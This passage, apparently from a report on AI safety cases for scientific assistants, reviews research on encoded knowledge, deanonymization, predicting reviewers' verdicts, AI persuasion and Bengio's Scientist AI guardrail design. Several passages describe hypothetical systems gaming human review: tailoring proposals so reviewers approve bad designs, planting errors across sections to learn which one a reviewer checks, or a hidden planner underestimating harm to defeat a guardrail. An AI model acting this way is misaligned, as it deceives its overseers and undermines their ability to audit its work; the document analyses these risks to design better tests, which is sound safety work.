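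These results show that probing a model's activations for the text reveals little about whether the model uses what it encodes. Probes trained on one version's activations worked almost equally well on the other version, although the two answered differently. Asking the model is no better as a test of what it encodes. A chemistry assistant could encode which laboratory made a molecule, and even use that information to predict binding, but still name the wrong laboratory when asked. A developer might then wrongly conclude that the assistant lacks the information. Laubrock measured use only for answering a direct question.

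### A shortcut or an answer made to please

When a model relies on where its input came from, the result is often bad science but no threat to anyone's oversight. The pathology models misjudged tissue because of the hospital it came from. Such errors could harm patients, but they depend on who produced the input and would be the same whoever read the result.

A safety case has to rule out outputs that depend on who will judge them. A developer could test for this by keeping the scientific task fixed and changing the reviewer. Suppose a system writes 100 proposals for reviewer A and 100 for reviewer B, on the same tasks, and both reviewers judge all 200 without knowing who each was written for. Each reviewer approves 70 of the proposals written for them and 50 of those written for the other. If experiments show that both sets contain the same number of good designs, the extra approvals come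 from the fit between proposal and reviewer.

Even this could be harmless, since a chemist may approve more good designs when they are in her usual notation and easier to follow. The developer should therefore look at the bad designs separately. If the chemist also approves more of those when the system tailors them to her, the system is exploiting something she overlooks.

Tang and colleagues make a similar distinction for search. They don't consider tailoring results to a user harmful in itself, since some diseases are more common in certain groups and a patient's background can make different documents relevant. They object to results that merely confirm a user's politics or are worse because of the user's dialect.

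Their retrievers also show that a system can produce output that suits its audience without predicting how the audience will react. A left-wing query is more similar to left-wing articles, so a retriever can favor them on similarity alone. A chemistry system that searches past reports for material to include in a proposal could flatter its reviewers in the same way if the request contains the reviewers' own wording. If bad designs pass, it makes little difference to an audit whether the flattery comes from matching words or from a model of the reviewer.

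A harmless shortcut can become harmful if the developers later train the network on reviewers' verdicts, because the network may already encode what it needs to suit the reviewers' tastes.

### How unused knowledge comes into use

The main objection to a safety case built on absence of use is that the evidence covers only the version of the network that was tested. A developer can intervene on the activations that encode the laboratory and find no effect on any output, but that result may not hold for another version.

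Laubrock tested how much training it takes to change this. He started with the base version of OLMo 2 and trained several copies on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. To these he added 1,994 judgements of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. One set of copies received the correct labels and another received random ones. These are the resulting values of d′:

| Test texts | Random labels | Correct labels |
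|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Each label carries at most one bit, so the correct labels supplied less than 250 bytes of information about authorship. That was enough to make the model's answers follow a distinction it had already encoded. Probes for authorship worked about as well after training as before, and probes fitted on the base model still worked on the trained copies' activations for the text.

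In the chat messages, the features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing. Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's activations for the news texts, before the copies were trained, and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the copies trained on correct labels, which was closer agreement than classifiers that counted words or letters in the same news texts achieved. The correlation was 0.04 for the copies trained on random labels. Training on correct labels had apparently connected the answer to features already in the activations, so the copies relied on them even in the chats, where they were misleading.

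Chemists who accept or reject 40 proposals a week would produce 2,000 verdicts in a year. The comparison with human and AI texts is limited, because those texts are easy to tell apart by counting words, and a reviewer's blind spots may not be encoded anywhere in a chemistry network. If the network's activations do contain information that predicts the verdicts, a year of ordinary feedback might be enough to train the network to use it.

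A model's use of what it encodes can also change when nobody trains for it. Laubrock searched the data from the first stage of post-training for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The models got better at judging truth and mostly got worse at judging who had written a text. This doesn't prove that the examples caused the difference, and his search could have missed requests with unusual wording. But a developer who tests for use before post-training should test again afterwards.

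### Forgetting and never having learned

A developer could respond by removing the knowledge. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose a particular ability. Developers can instead filter the training data so that the model never acquires that ability. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

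They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all of the text and some on filtered text. Their stronger filter removed about 8 per cent of the main training data by dropping every document with at least two terms from a list. The filtered models knew much less about the target subject but did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

The approaches differed when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further. They report that further training can undo earlier methods of suppressing knowledge in a finished model within several hundred steps, and often sooner. They tested one of the best of these methods, and it quickly stopped working even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology. The filtered models learned nothing about the target subject from that unrelated text, and they learned little about it even from 10,000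 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the subject.

One explanation, from Jain and colleagues in 2023, is that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain in the model. A little more training removes the wrapper and the ability returns. A model trained on filtered data never had the ability, so it must learn the subject from the beginning. For a human-free system, this is a strong reason to exclude material about people before training, as the original proposals intended, instead of trying to make a general model forget it.

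It is uncertain how well the result would carry over to knowledge of people. Dangerous biology is a narrow subject with its own vocabulary, so a list of terms is enough to find most of it. Beliefs, wishes and attempts to persuade appear in almost every kind of writing, and a filter strict enough to remove them from scientific papers would leave few papers. Filtering also did not stop the models from using information about dangerous biology when it was included in a prompt.

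Filtering helps even less with traces of the source, because they remain in the molecules themselves. A network trained only on molecules would have to learn from scratch what reviewers believe and how to persuade them. It would probably learn sooner which laboratory styles get approved, because it may already encode the styles and might need only a few thousand verdicts to make the connection.

Tests of ignorance can also mislead. The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from has four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. A test of what a system knows about reviewers would need similar care, because a system could predict many verdicts just by assuming that reviewers reject anything expensive.

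A developer could directly measure how easily a network would start using knowledge that it encodes but doesn't yet use. They would train copies of the network on increasing numbers of reviewers' verdicts and record when the outputs begin to depend on the reviewer. Repeating this with a copy that has information about the laboratory erased from its activations, or with a network trained from scratch on filtered data, would show how much the encoded traces speed this up. If the ordinary network needs 500 verdicts and the comparison network needs 50,000, the traces matter a great deal, even though neither network used them at first.

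## When can a model predict or influence a particular researcher?

A network may use what it encodes about a laboratory and still be unable to predict or influence anyone who works there. The third threshold, person-level capability, covers four abilities: identifying a person from their work, predicting their views or choices, predicting how they will judge a given output, and changing what they believe or do.

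A system can have one of these abilities without having the next. One that recognises a molecule as the work of the head of Laboratory 12 may, like the classifier that recognised chemists in ChEMBL, have no information about her opinions. If it also has information that she distrusts palladium catalysts, it could still wrongly predict that she will reject a proposal that uses one, because she may be in a hurry or overlook a step in an appendix. And if it correctly predicts a rejection, it may still be unable to change her mind. Persuasion also doesn't require the other abilities, since a stranger with a good argument might convince her without knowing who she is.

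The evidence on all four comes mainly from general language models, which are not human-free because they learn from enormous amounts of text by and about people. Their results give a rough upper limit for a system of similar general ability that was not trained on such text, but they don't apply to protein models.

### Identifying people from what they write

Most of the studies that traced molecules, DNA and papers to their makers chose from a list of known candidates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model search the whole web. They tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and personal links from the summaries. A second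 model with web search then tried to identify each person. It identified 226 of the 338 correctly (67 per cent), named the wrong person for 25, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a smaller test, Lermen and colleagues tried to identify researchers from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Anthropic had interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI, and the test covered the 33 who had talked about their past research. The model gave names for 11 of them, and the team judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them.

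With the method tuned so that 99 per cent of its answers were right, Lermen and colleagues found 45.1 per cent of the matches between Hacker News users and LinkedIn profiles, but only 2.8 per cent of the matches between Reddit users' accounts in different film communities. The Hacker News result probably overstates how well the method works on other people, because people who link a forum account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide.

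The ability to identify a reviewer may matter less in an audit than it seems, because developers may tell the system who will review its work, and the system can exploit a mistake most chemists make without knowing who the reviewer is. Identification becomes more useful if it leads to the reviewer's papers, talks and old reviews, from which the system could try to predict her views.

### Predicting views and choices

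*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to predict individuals' views. An AI voice interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for money. The researchers then put each person's own account into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the real ones. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

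The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes:

| Basis for the prediction | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

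People don't answer consistently, so even a perfect simulation could hardly do better than 79.5 per cent. Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were only about one percentage point more accurate than always giving the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the person's own consistency.

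The interview and surveys didn't help predict what people did in the economic games, such as how much money they shared with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographics alone, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. A model can therefore get much better at predicting what people say about themselves without getting any better at predicting their behavior.

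Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker results on unfamiliar topics. They built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Accuracy was one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The full twins scored 0.748, and twins given only demographics scored 0.746. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

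For each question, Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The correlation averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.145 for twins given only demographics. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because the model had to generalise further in Peng and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues interviewed people about their lives and their views on society, which the General Social Survey also covers, although the researchers removed questions that overlapped directly. Peng and colleagues asked questions whose answers are hard to predict from a personality test. If the head of Laboratory 12 has published 50 papers on catalysts, those papers might help a model predict her opinion of a new catalyst much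 more than her opinion of a new safety procedure.

A little information about a person can also mislead a model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gave four language models people's demographics and asked them to answer as those people would. None of the models predicted individuals better than the best simple statistical baseline. On questions about values in 63 countries, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. They also exaggerated the differences between groups. Americans' politics explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to about 67 per cent of the variation in the models' answers.

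A laboratory is also a group label, so a language model that recognises a reviewer's laboratory might predict her opinions from a stereotype of it and be no more accurate than if it had treated her as a typical chemist.

### Predicting a verdict

Reviewers often agree, so a model can predict many of their verdicts without knowing who they are. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. They removed authors' names, affiliations and other clues, and gave the models no information about the reviewers. Half of the test papers had been accepted, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The best model was right for 68 per cent of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It was right for 77 per cent of a second collection, for which the researchers had to infer which papers had been rejected.

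Even a perfect predictor would make mistakes, because peer-review decisions are partly random. In one experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and each would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. Konan and colleagues estimate from this that the best possible accuracy on a balanced set of accepted and rejected papers is about 80 per cent. Their models did best on papers that reviewers had rated very high or very low, and barely better than chance on those in the middle. The choice of reviewer probably matters most for the middling papers, so knowledge of a particular reviewer could also improve predictions most for those papers.

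General language models can approximate the average reviewer without special training. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared scores, scaled from 0 to 1, for 504 ICLR papers from 2026. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average of a paper's other reviewers than a human reviewer did, with an agreement of 0.882 against 0.835. Two other models did worse than the human reviewers. Cautious scores do well on this measure because a middling score is never far from the average. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that GPT-5's ratings of chatbot answers followed the group's average more closely than those of 29 of 36 individual raters.

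Scores for grant applications were harder to predict. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall (2026) compared models' scores with those of reviewers and of the panel members who met later. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, nearly as high as the 0.24 between two reviewers. They correlated at only 0.14 with an individual panel member's, compared with 0.38 between two members. The panel members evidently shared some basis for their scores that the model missed, perhaps the reviews they had read or their discussion.

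To predict a particular judge, a system needs to know how that judge differs from the others. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the first, the second or neither. A language model predicted an annotator's new judgements after seeing between one and eight earlier ones. In the best case, these examples raised its accuracy by 9.9 percentage points. The annotators' explanations of their choices helped most, while records of their clicks and reading times often made the predictions worse. Annotators who often disagreed with the others were harder to predict.

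The 9.9-point figure probably overstates the usual gain, because it is the best result from many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information, each tested with a single random choice of examples. Examples can also help by showing the model how the task works, regardless of who made the judgements. Separating this effect from knowledge of the annotator requires a control that uses someone else's examples.

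A model can sometimes predict a particular person's verdict from a table of verdicts alone, without text or psychology. *DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that predicts a US Supreme Court justice's vote from the other eight justices' votes in the same case and everyone's votes in earlier cases, ignoring what the cases are about. It predicted 83 per cent of individual votes correctly, though copying the majority of the other eight might also work fairly well because the justices' votes are correlated.

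In an audit, predicting a typical reviewer's verdict may be dangerous enough, even without predicting a particular reviewer's. Suppose a typical reviewer would approve 10 of a system's 100 bad designs. A predictor picks out 8 of those 10, along with 8 of the 90 that the reviewer would reject. If the system submits only these 16 designs, the reviewer approves half of them instead of one in ten. The system has used only what reviewers usually miss and needs no information about the particular reviewer. Konan and colleagues' models have an easier task, because they predict which papers reviewers accept, and most of those papers may deserve acceptance. Testing whether models can predict which flawed papers will pass would measure the danger more directly.

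### Changing someone's mind

The strongest results are on influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation about it with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. Participants did not know which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

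The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the ordinary members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the proposals. These are the results in percentage points:

| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
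| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably make them more persuasive. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

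The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

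In the fourth experiment, the AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence.

Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading would do little to protect an audit, where a reviewer may approve a design minutes after reading the argument for it.

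It is uncertain how far these results apply to scientific review. The participants were online volunteers discussing public policy, whereas a chemist can check a claim about a reaction against the literature or in the laboratory. The AI's lead over humans was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). But even an expert has limited time. Suppose a proposal makes 37 claims, one of them false, and the reviewer can check 12 chosen at random. She will miss the false claim about two-thirds of the time (25 in 37), whether or not the system knows anything about her.

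### How much personal information adds

An earlier set of experiments measured directly what a persuader gains from knowing the other person. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. In some conversations, the model knew the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Some versions also used nine facts such as age, sex and party. These are the average gains from personal information and from three other changes:

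| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Adding personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts changes of opinion | 2.32 |

The gain from personal information did not exceed one point in any version. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, so the 0.43-point gain is about a twentieth of that.

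The last row shows how a model's predictions can be used to influence people. The researchers trained one model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, had the persuading model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to change it most. The gain of 2.32 points was for two open models. For models that had already been through their developers' own training, the gain averaged only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models may write such similar replies that choosing between them makes little difference. A system that can predict reactions may therefore still have few ways to change them.

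Other studies have found mixed results on whether personal information makes a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation "a decisive factor", citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent in a debate, the odds that it would persuade them were 81.2 per cent higher than for a human without such information. But because the persuader and the information both differ in this comparison, it doesn't show how much the information helped GPT-4. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Matz and colleagues found a significant advantage for AI messages that matched a person's psychological profile. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes mixed evidence, including several large studies in which personal targeting added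 little to a strong general message.

Wrong information about a person can be worse than none. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals matched to the recipient raised more money than general ones in only one of two studies, while appeals written for a different kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A system that guessed a reviewer's tastes from her laboratory's style would risk the same mismatch, especially if it exaggerated differences between groups, as Chen and colleagues' models did.

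The low figure for personal information measures only what a model gains from knowing about someone before the conversation. Even the models without that information could respond to what the person wrote. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from answering a person's particular objections, although a conversation also gives the model room for more facts.

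If most of a model's persuasive effect comes from general arguments, a test for knowledge of named individuals misses the main route of influence. A scientific assistant that can't identify any reviewer or predict any reviewer's opinions could still persuade reviewers to approve a bad design. It could do this by producing many plausible claims about chemistry, an ability developers want in an assistant trained on scientific papers. A network that only outputs binding strengths can't make arguments. A better test would show some reviewers a flawed design with the assistant's arguments and others the same design with a plain description, and compare how often they approve it.

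### Learning about people during use

The safety case set out at the start assumes that nobody teaches the system about people once it is in use. But the models in the studies by Park, Peng and He and their colleagues got their information about the individuals they imitated from the prompt. A tester who checked such a model for information about one of Park and colleagues' participants before giving it her interview might have found none. Seconds after receiving the interview, the model could have predicted 69 per cent of her answers.

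A scientific assistant could receive similar material in ordinary use, without anyone planning it. A chemist might attach five of her own papers, paste in last year's review comments, or explain why she rejected the previous proposal.

A model can also learn about a person from conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) gives examples of language models that adapted their arguments to the other person. After one person mentioned being a "lab tech", the model reframed the discussion to suit a scientific way of thinking. Another model inferred from a complaint about blocked traffic that the person cared about practical effects, and switched from principles to examples. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often adapting the argument works.

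*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT store memories about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Much of what a system stores may be useless. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), human annotators judged only about 20 per cent of the personal details extracted from people's conversation histories to be relevant to a given request, while language models judged 40 to 60 per cent to be relevant.

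Repeated feedback can reveal a reviewer's habits even if nobody describes them. Suppose a reviewer always checks the same one of a proposal's eight sections and trusts the rest. The system puts a small error in four of the sections. If she rejects the proposal, the section she checks is one of those four, and if she approves it, the section is one of the other four. The system then puts errors in half of the remaining sections, and so on. Since each verdict halves the possibilities, three are enough:

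8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After that, the system can put a serious error in any of the other seven sections. Real reviewers are less consistent, so a system would need more verdicts. It would also need a way to retain them, such as a memory, a long conversation or further training. A system that starts fresh with each proposal and never sees the verdicts cannot learn this way, although its developers may still select for the same flaws when they revise the system.

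How much a system can learn during use depends on what its training prepared it for. A protein model can't read a chemist's papers or understand her comments, but a model trained on scientific literature probably can, even if it has never seen a biography or a personal message. A network that takes numerical input could learn from a table of verdicts, as the Supreme Court model did.

A test of stored knowledge is therefore incomplete. The tester should also measure how much the system's predictions improve when it has the papers, comments and verdicts that it will see in use. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) sets out a similar test for judges. The test hides the judge's name and compares a language model's accuracy with and without a profile based on the judge's past opinions.

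For reviewers, the tester would need a third condition in which the system reads other people's verdicts. Suppose a system predicts 60 per cent of a chemist's verdicts without any examples, 70 per cent after reading 40 verdicts by her colleagues, and 75 per cent after reading 40 of her own. Ten points of the 15-point gain come from learning how chemists judge proposals, and only five from learning about her. Deleting her name and past reviews from the system's files would remove at most those five.

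## Can a scientific AI be safe while knowing a great deal about people?

Keeping a system ignorant of people is hard if it has to read scientific papers and talk to chemists. The Scientist AI proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would be free to learn as much about people as its data allow. Its safety would come from having no goals rather than from ignorance. Even if it could predict exactly how a reviewer would react, it would have no reason to exploit the prediction.

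In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio argued for AI built to understand the world instead of pursuing goals, and for using it to monitor AI agents, which do pursue goals. LawZero, the non-profit organisation where he is scientific director, is developing the design. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three parts: the actions open to a system, its preference for some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. They want to limit the first two while increasing the third. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) followed in June 2026 with a formal argument, and was revised in July.

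A disinterested predictor is a model trained so that the consequences of its answers never shape which answers it gives. Bengio and colleagues write on LawZero's website that such a predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes it brings about, but the July version says only that it "is given no stake". The second wording is more careful because training could still produce a stake by accident, and much of the formal argument is about how likely that is.

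### Recording who said what

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so it will tend to repeat that the Earth is flat if enough pages contain that claim. Developers of a Scientist AI would rewrite the data before training on it. A sentence from a paper would become a record that a named author made a claim in a given venue on a given date. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act and the rewriting contextualisation. Only direct measurements, computational outputs and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

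The predictor takes a question and outputs a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the result of updating broad initial beliefs on every record in the data. A second model, the Explainer, generates statements that might account for a record, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. If a record shows someone making a claim, the Explainer must include that claim among its statements, so the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true as well as whether someone would make it.

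The author's identity is useful evidence for this. Suppose one molecule in ten binds strongly to a protein, and Laboratories 12 and 40 both report strong binding for 90 per cent of the molecules that have it. Laboratory 12 also reports it for 30 per cent of the molecules that don't, and Laboratory 40 for only 2 per cent. If a laboratory reports strong binding, the chance that the report is right is:

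Laboratory 12: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Laboratory 40: (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.83

The developers put the laboratory's name in the data on purpose, so recovering it from this system's activations with a probe is no objection to the design. Swapping the two names should also change the answer. The predictor is even meant to forecast other people's plans and lies. Fornasiere and colleagues write that each claim that the Earth is flat would only sharpen the model's understanding of the people who make it.

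Recording confirmed facts separately from communication acts also addresses Christiano's worry about a model that predicts what its judges will say instead of answering honestly. A Scientist AI would assign separate probabilities to "the catalyst is stable" and "the judges say that the catalyst is stable". But in psychology or history, almost all the data are communication acts, so the predictor would have few confirmed facts to learn from. It might come to treat "this is true" as meaning "people say this". Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning instead, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts, but they present this as an assumption for developers to test.

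### Withholding dangerous answers

The code around the predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if the system gives the answer, and how likely it is if the system gives none. Call these probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₀. The scaffold compares their log-odds:

increase = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

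If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the scaffold's guardrail would withhold the answer.

However, small increases can accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass, but if the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 1 to about 36 per cent. Designers therefore also set a limit for the system's whole period of use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that checking single answers doesn't guarantee the system will stay within this limit, even with ideal predictions, so developers must check this separately or assume it.

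### Training without feedback from the world

The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could defeat it by underestimating the harm. Consequence-invariant training is meant to keep such goals from forming. The data stay fixed during training, and the objective measures only how far the predictor's answers are from the posterior. Developers may not reward or select a version of the predictor based on the actual or possible effects of people using its answers. They may add later events to the data for a future model, but only as ordinary records to explain.

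This rules out the common commercial practice of keeping whichever version of a model users like best. That practice selects models for their effects on people, even if the company trained each version on fixed data.

An accurate predictor can still be unsafe, because some forecasts make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues imagine a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor gives a step to the right a probability between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the real probability. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so the predictor's forecasts could steer the marker towards a chosen place and still be accurate.

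Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training using symmetry. One such symmetry swaps left and right in every possible future without changing the past or the futures' initial probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its mirror image alike, and does the same for every other swap of this kind. A predictor that had the symmetry itself could not pull the marker towards position 5 from both sides, because it would also have to pull it towards −5 from the mirrored positions. It could still pull the marker towards zero, which the swap leaves in place. Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained predictor will almost certainly lack it, and they admit that the condition is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

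Forecasts about people raise the same problem. Suppose a chemist who sees a forecast of *q* for her own approval will then approve with probability 0.2 + 0.5*q*. The scaffold would look for a forecast that remains correct after she has seen it:

*q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, so *q* = 0.4

In other cases, as with the marker, several forecasts may be correct in this way. The scaffold then chooses among them by explicit rules, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. People can inspect this choice between possible futures because it is made in code instead of hidden in the network's weights.

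### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe as long as the guardrail works with ideal predictions. Real training never produces an exact match, so the main theorem covers imperfect predictors. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm above the limit for the whole period of use.

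Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their loss, the score for how far they are from the posterior. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the networks' weights are still random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then, at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because the overall share is an average over the groups and no group's share can exceed *C* × *R*. The hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are both small.

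The case for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many errors that all serve the same plan. In one of their examples, the predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require it to pass 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one predictor in 100 makes any particular error of this kind, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is:

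0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The number depends heavily on errors being independent, although Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume this. A network's errors are often related because it uses the same internal features for many questions. If all the errors for one user come from a single misunderstanding, only 100 independent errors remain, and the share is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If one misunderstanding of what counts as harm causes the errors for every user, the share is one in 100. Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this point in an appendix, where they say the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary a lot with little effect on their loss.

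The theorem also leaves out harm that could easily result from a single ordinary mistake. If one wrong answer leads a chemist to approve an explosive synthesis, the chemist may be hurt without any coordination.

The argument against a large *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared a feature that the training process responds to. Bengio and colleagues suggest comparing predictors with the same loss to see whether such features reveal which ones are dangerous. If they do, *C* may be large.

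Kumar and Garrabrant described one possible accident of this kind, in which a network trained to predict people ends up containing a planner with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's statements or have to make coordinated errors, which the training objective penalises.

The strength of that penalty depends on how often training includes questions about harm. If these make up 1 per cent of the training questions and the planner lies on one in 1,000 of them, it lies on only one training question in 100,000, which could have a tiny effect on its average loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give questions about harm real weight, but they don't say how much would be enough. They also concede that a network may hold information it cannot express in words, which the Explainer's statements would not reveal.

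### Limits and tests

The guarantee covers only harm from goals that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computing power, data that somebody has selected to produce a harmful result, or an agent built around the predictor. Contextualisation exists only as a list of requirements, with no finished method for turning a library of papers into suitable records.

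Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that it would be "astronomically unlikely" for the system to achieve a difficult and harmful goal. The published theorem supports this only if *C* and *R* are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Sampling accurate predictors at random would also be very hard, because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

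The paper leaves empirical validation to future work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio said the plan was still to build an early, rough version, but that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to it because it wouldn't meet all the conditions. Testing such a version could show whether contextualised data make a model more honest without making it less capable, but it couldn't show whether dangerous predictors are as rare as the theorem requires.

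Bengio's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised two practical criticisms. The first was that a predictor much less intelligent than the agent it monitors could be fooled. Bengio agreed, but thought a guardrail would need less computing power because its task is more specialised. Wiblin also recalled the criticism that the predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent, because someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the most promising one. Bengio plans to build an agent roughly this way and hopes to extend the guarantees to it by training the agent and its guardrail together. Research that requires experiments also needs some agency, which under the 2026 paper's proposal would come from code or people outside the predictor.

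### If disinterest fails

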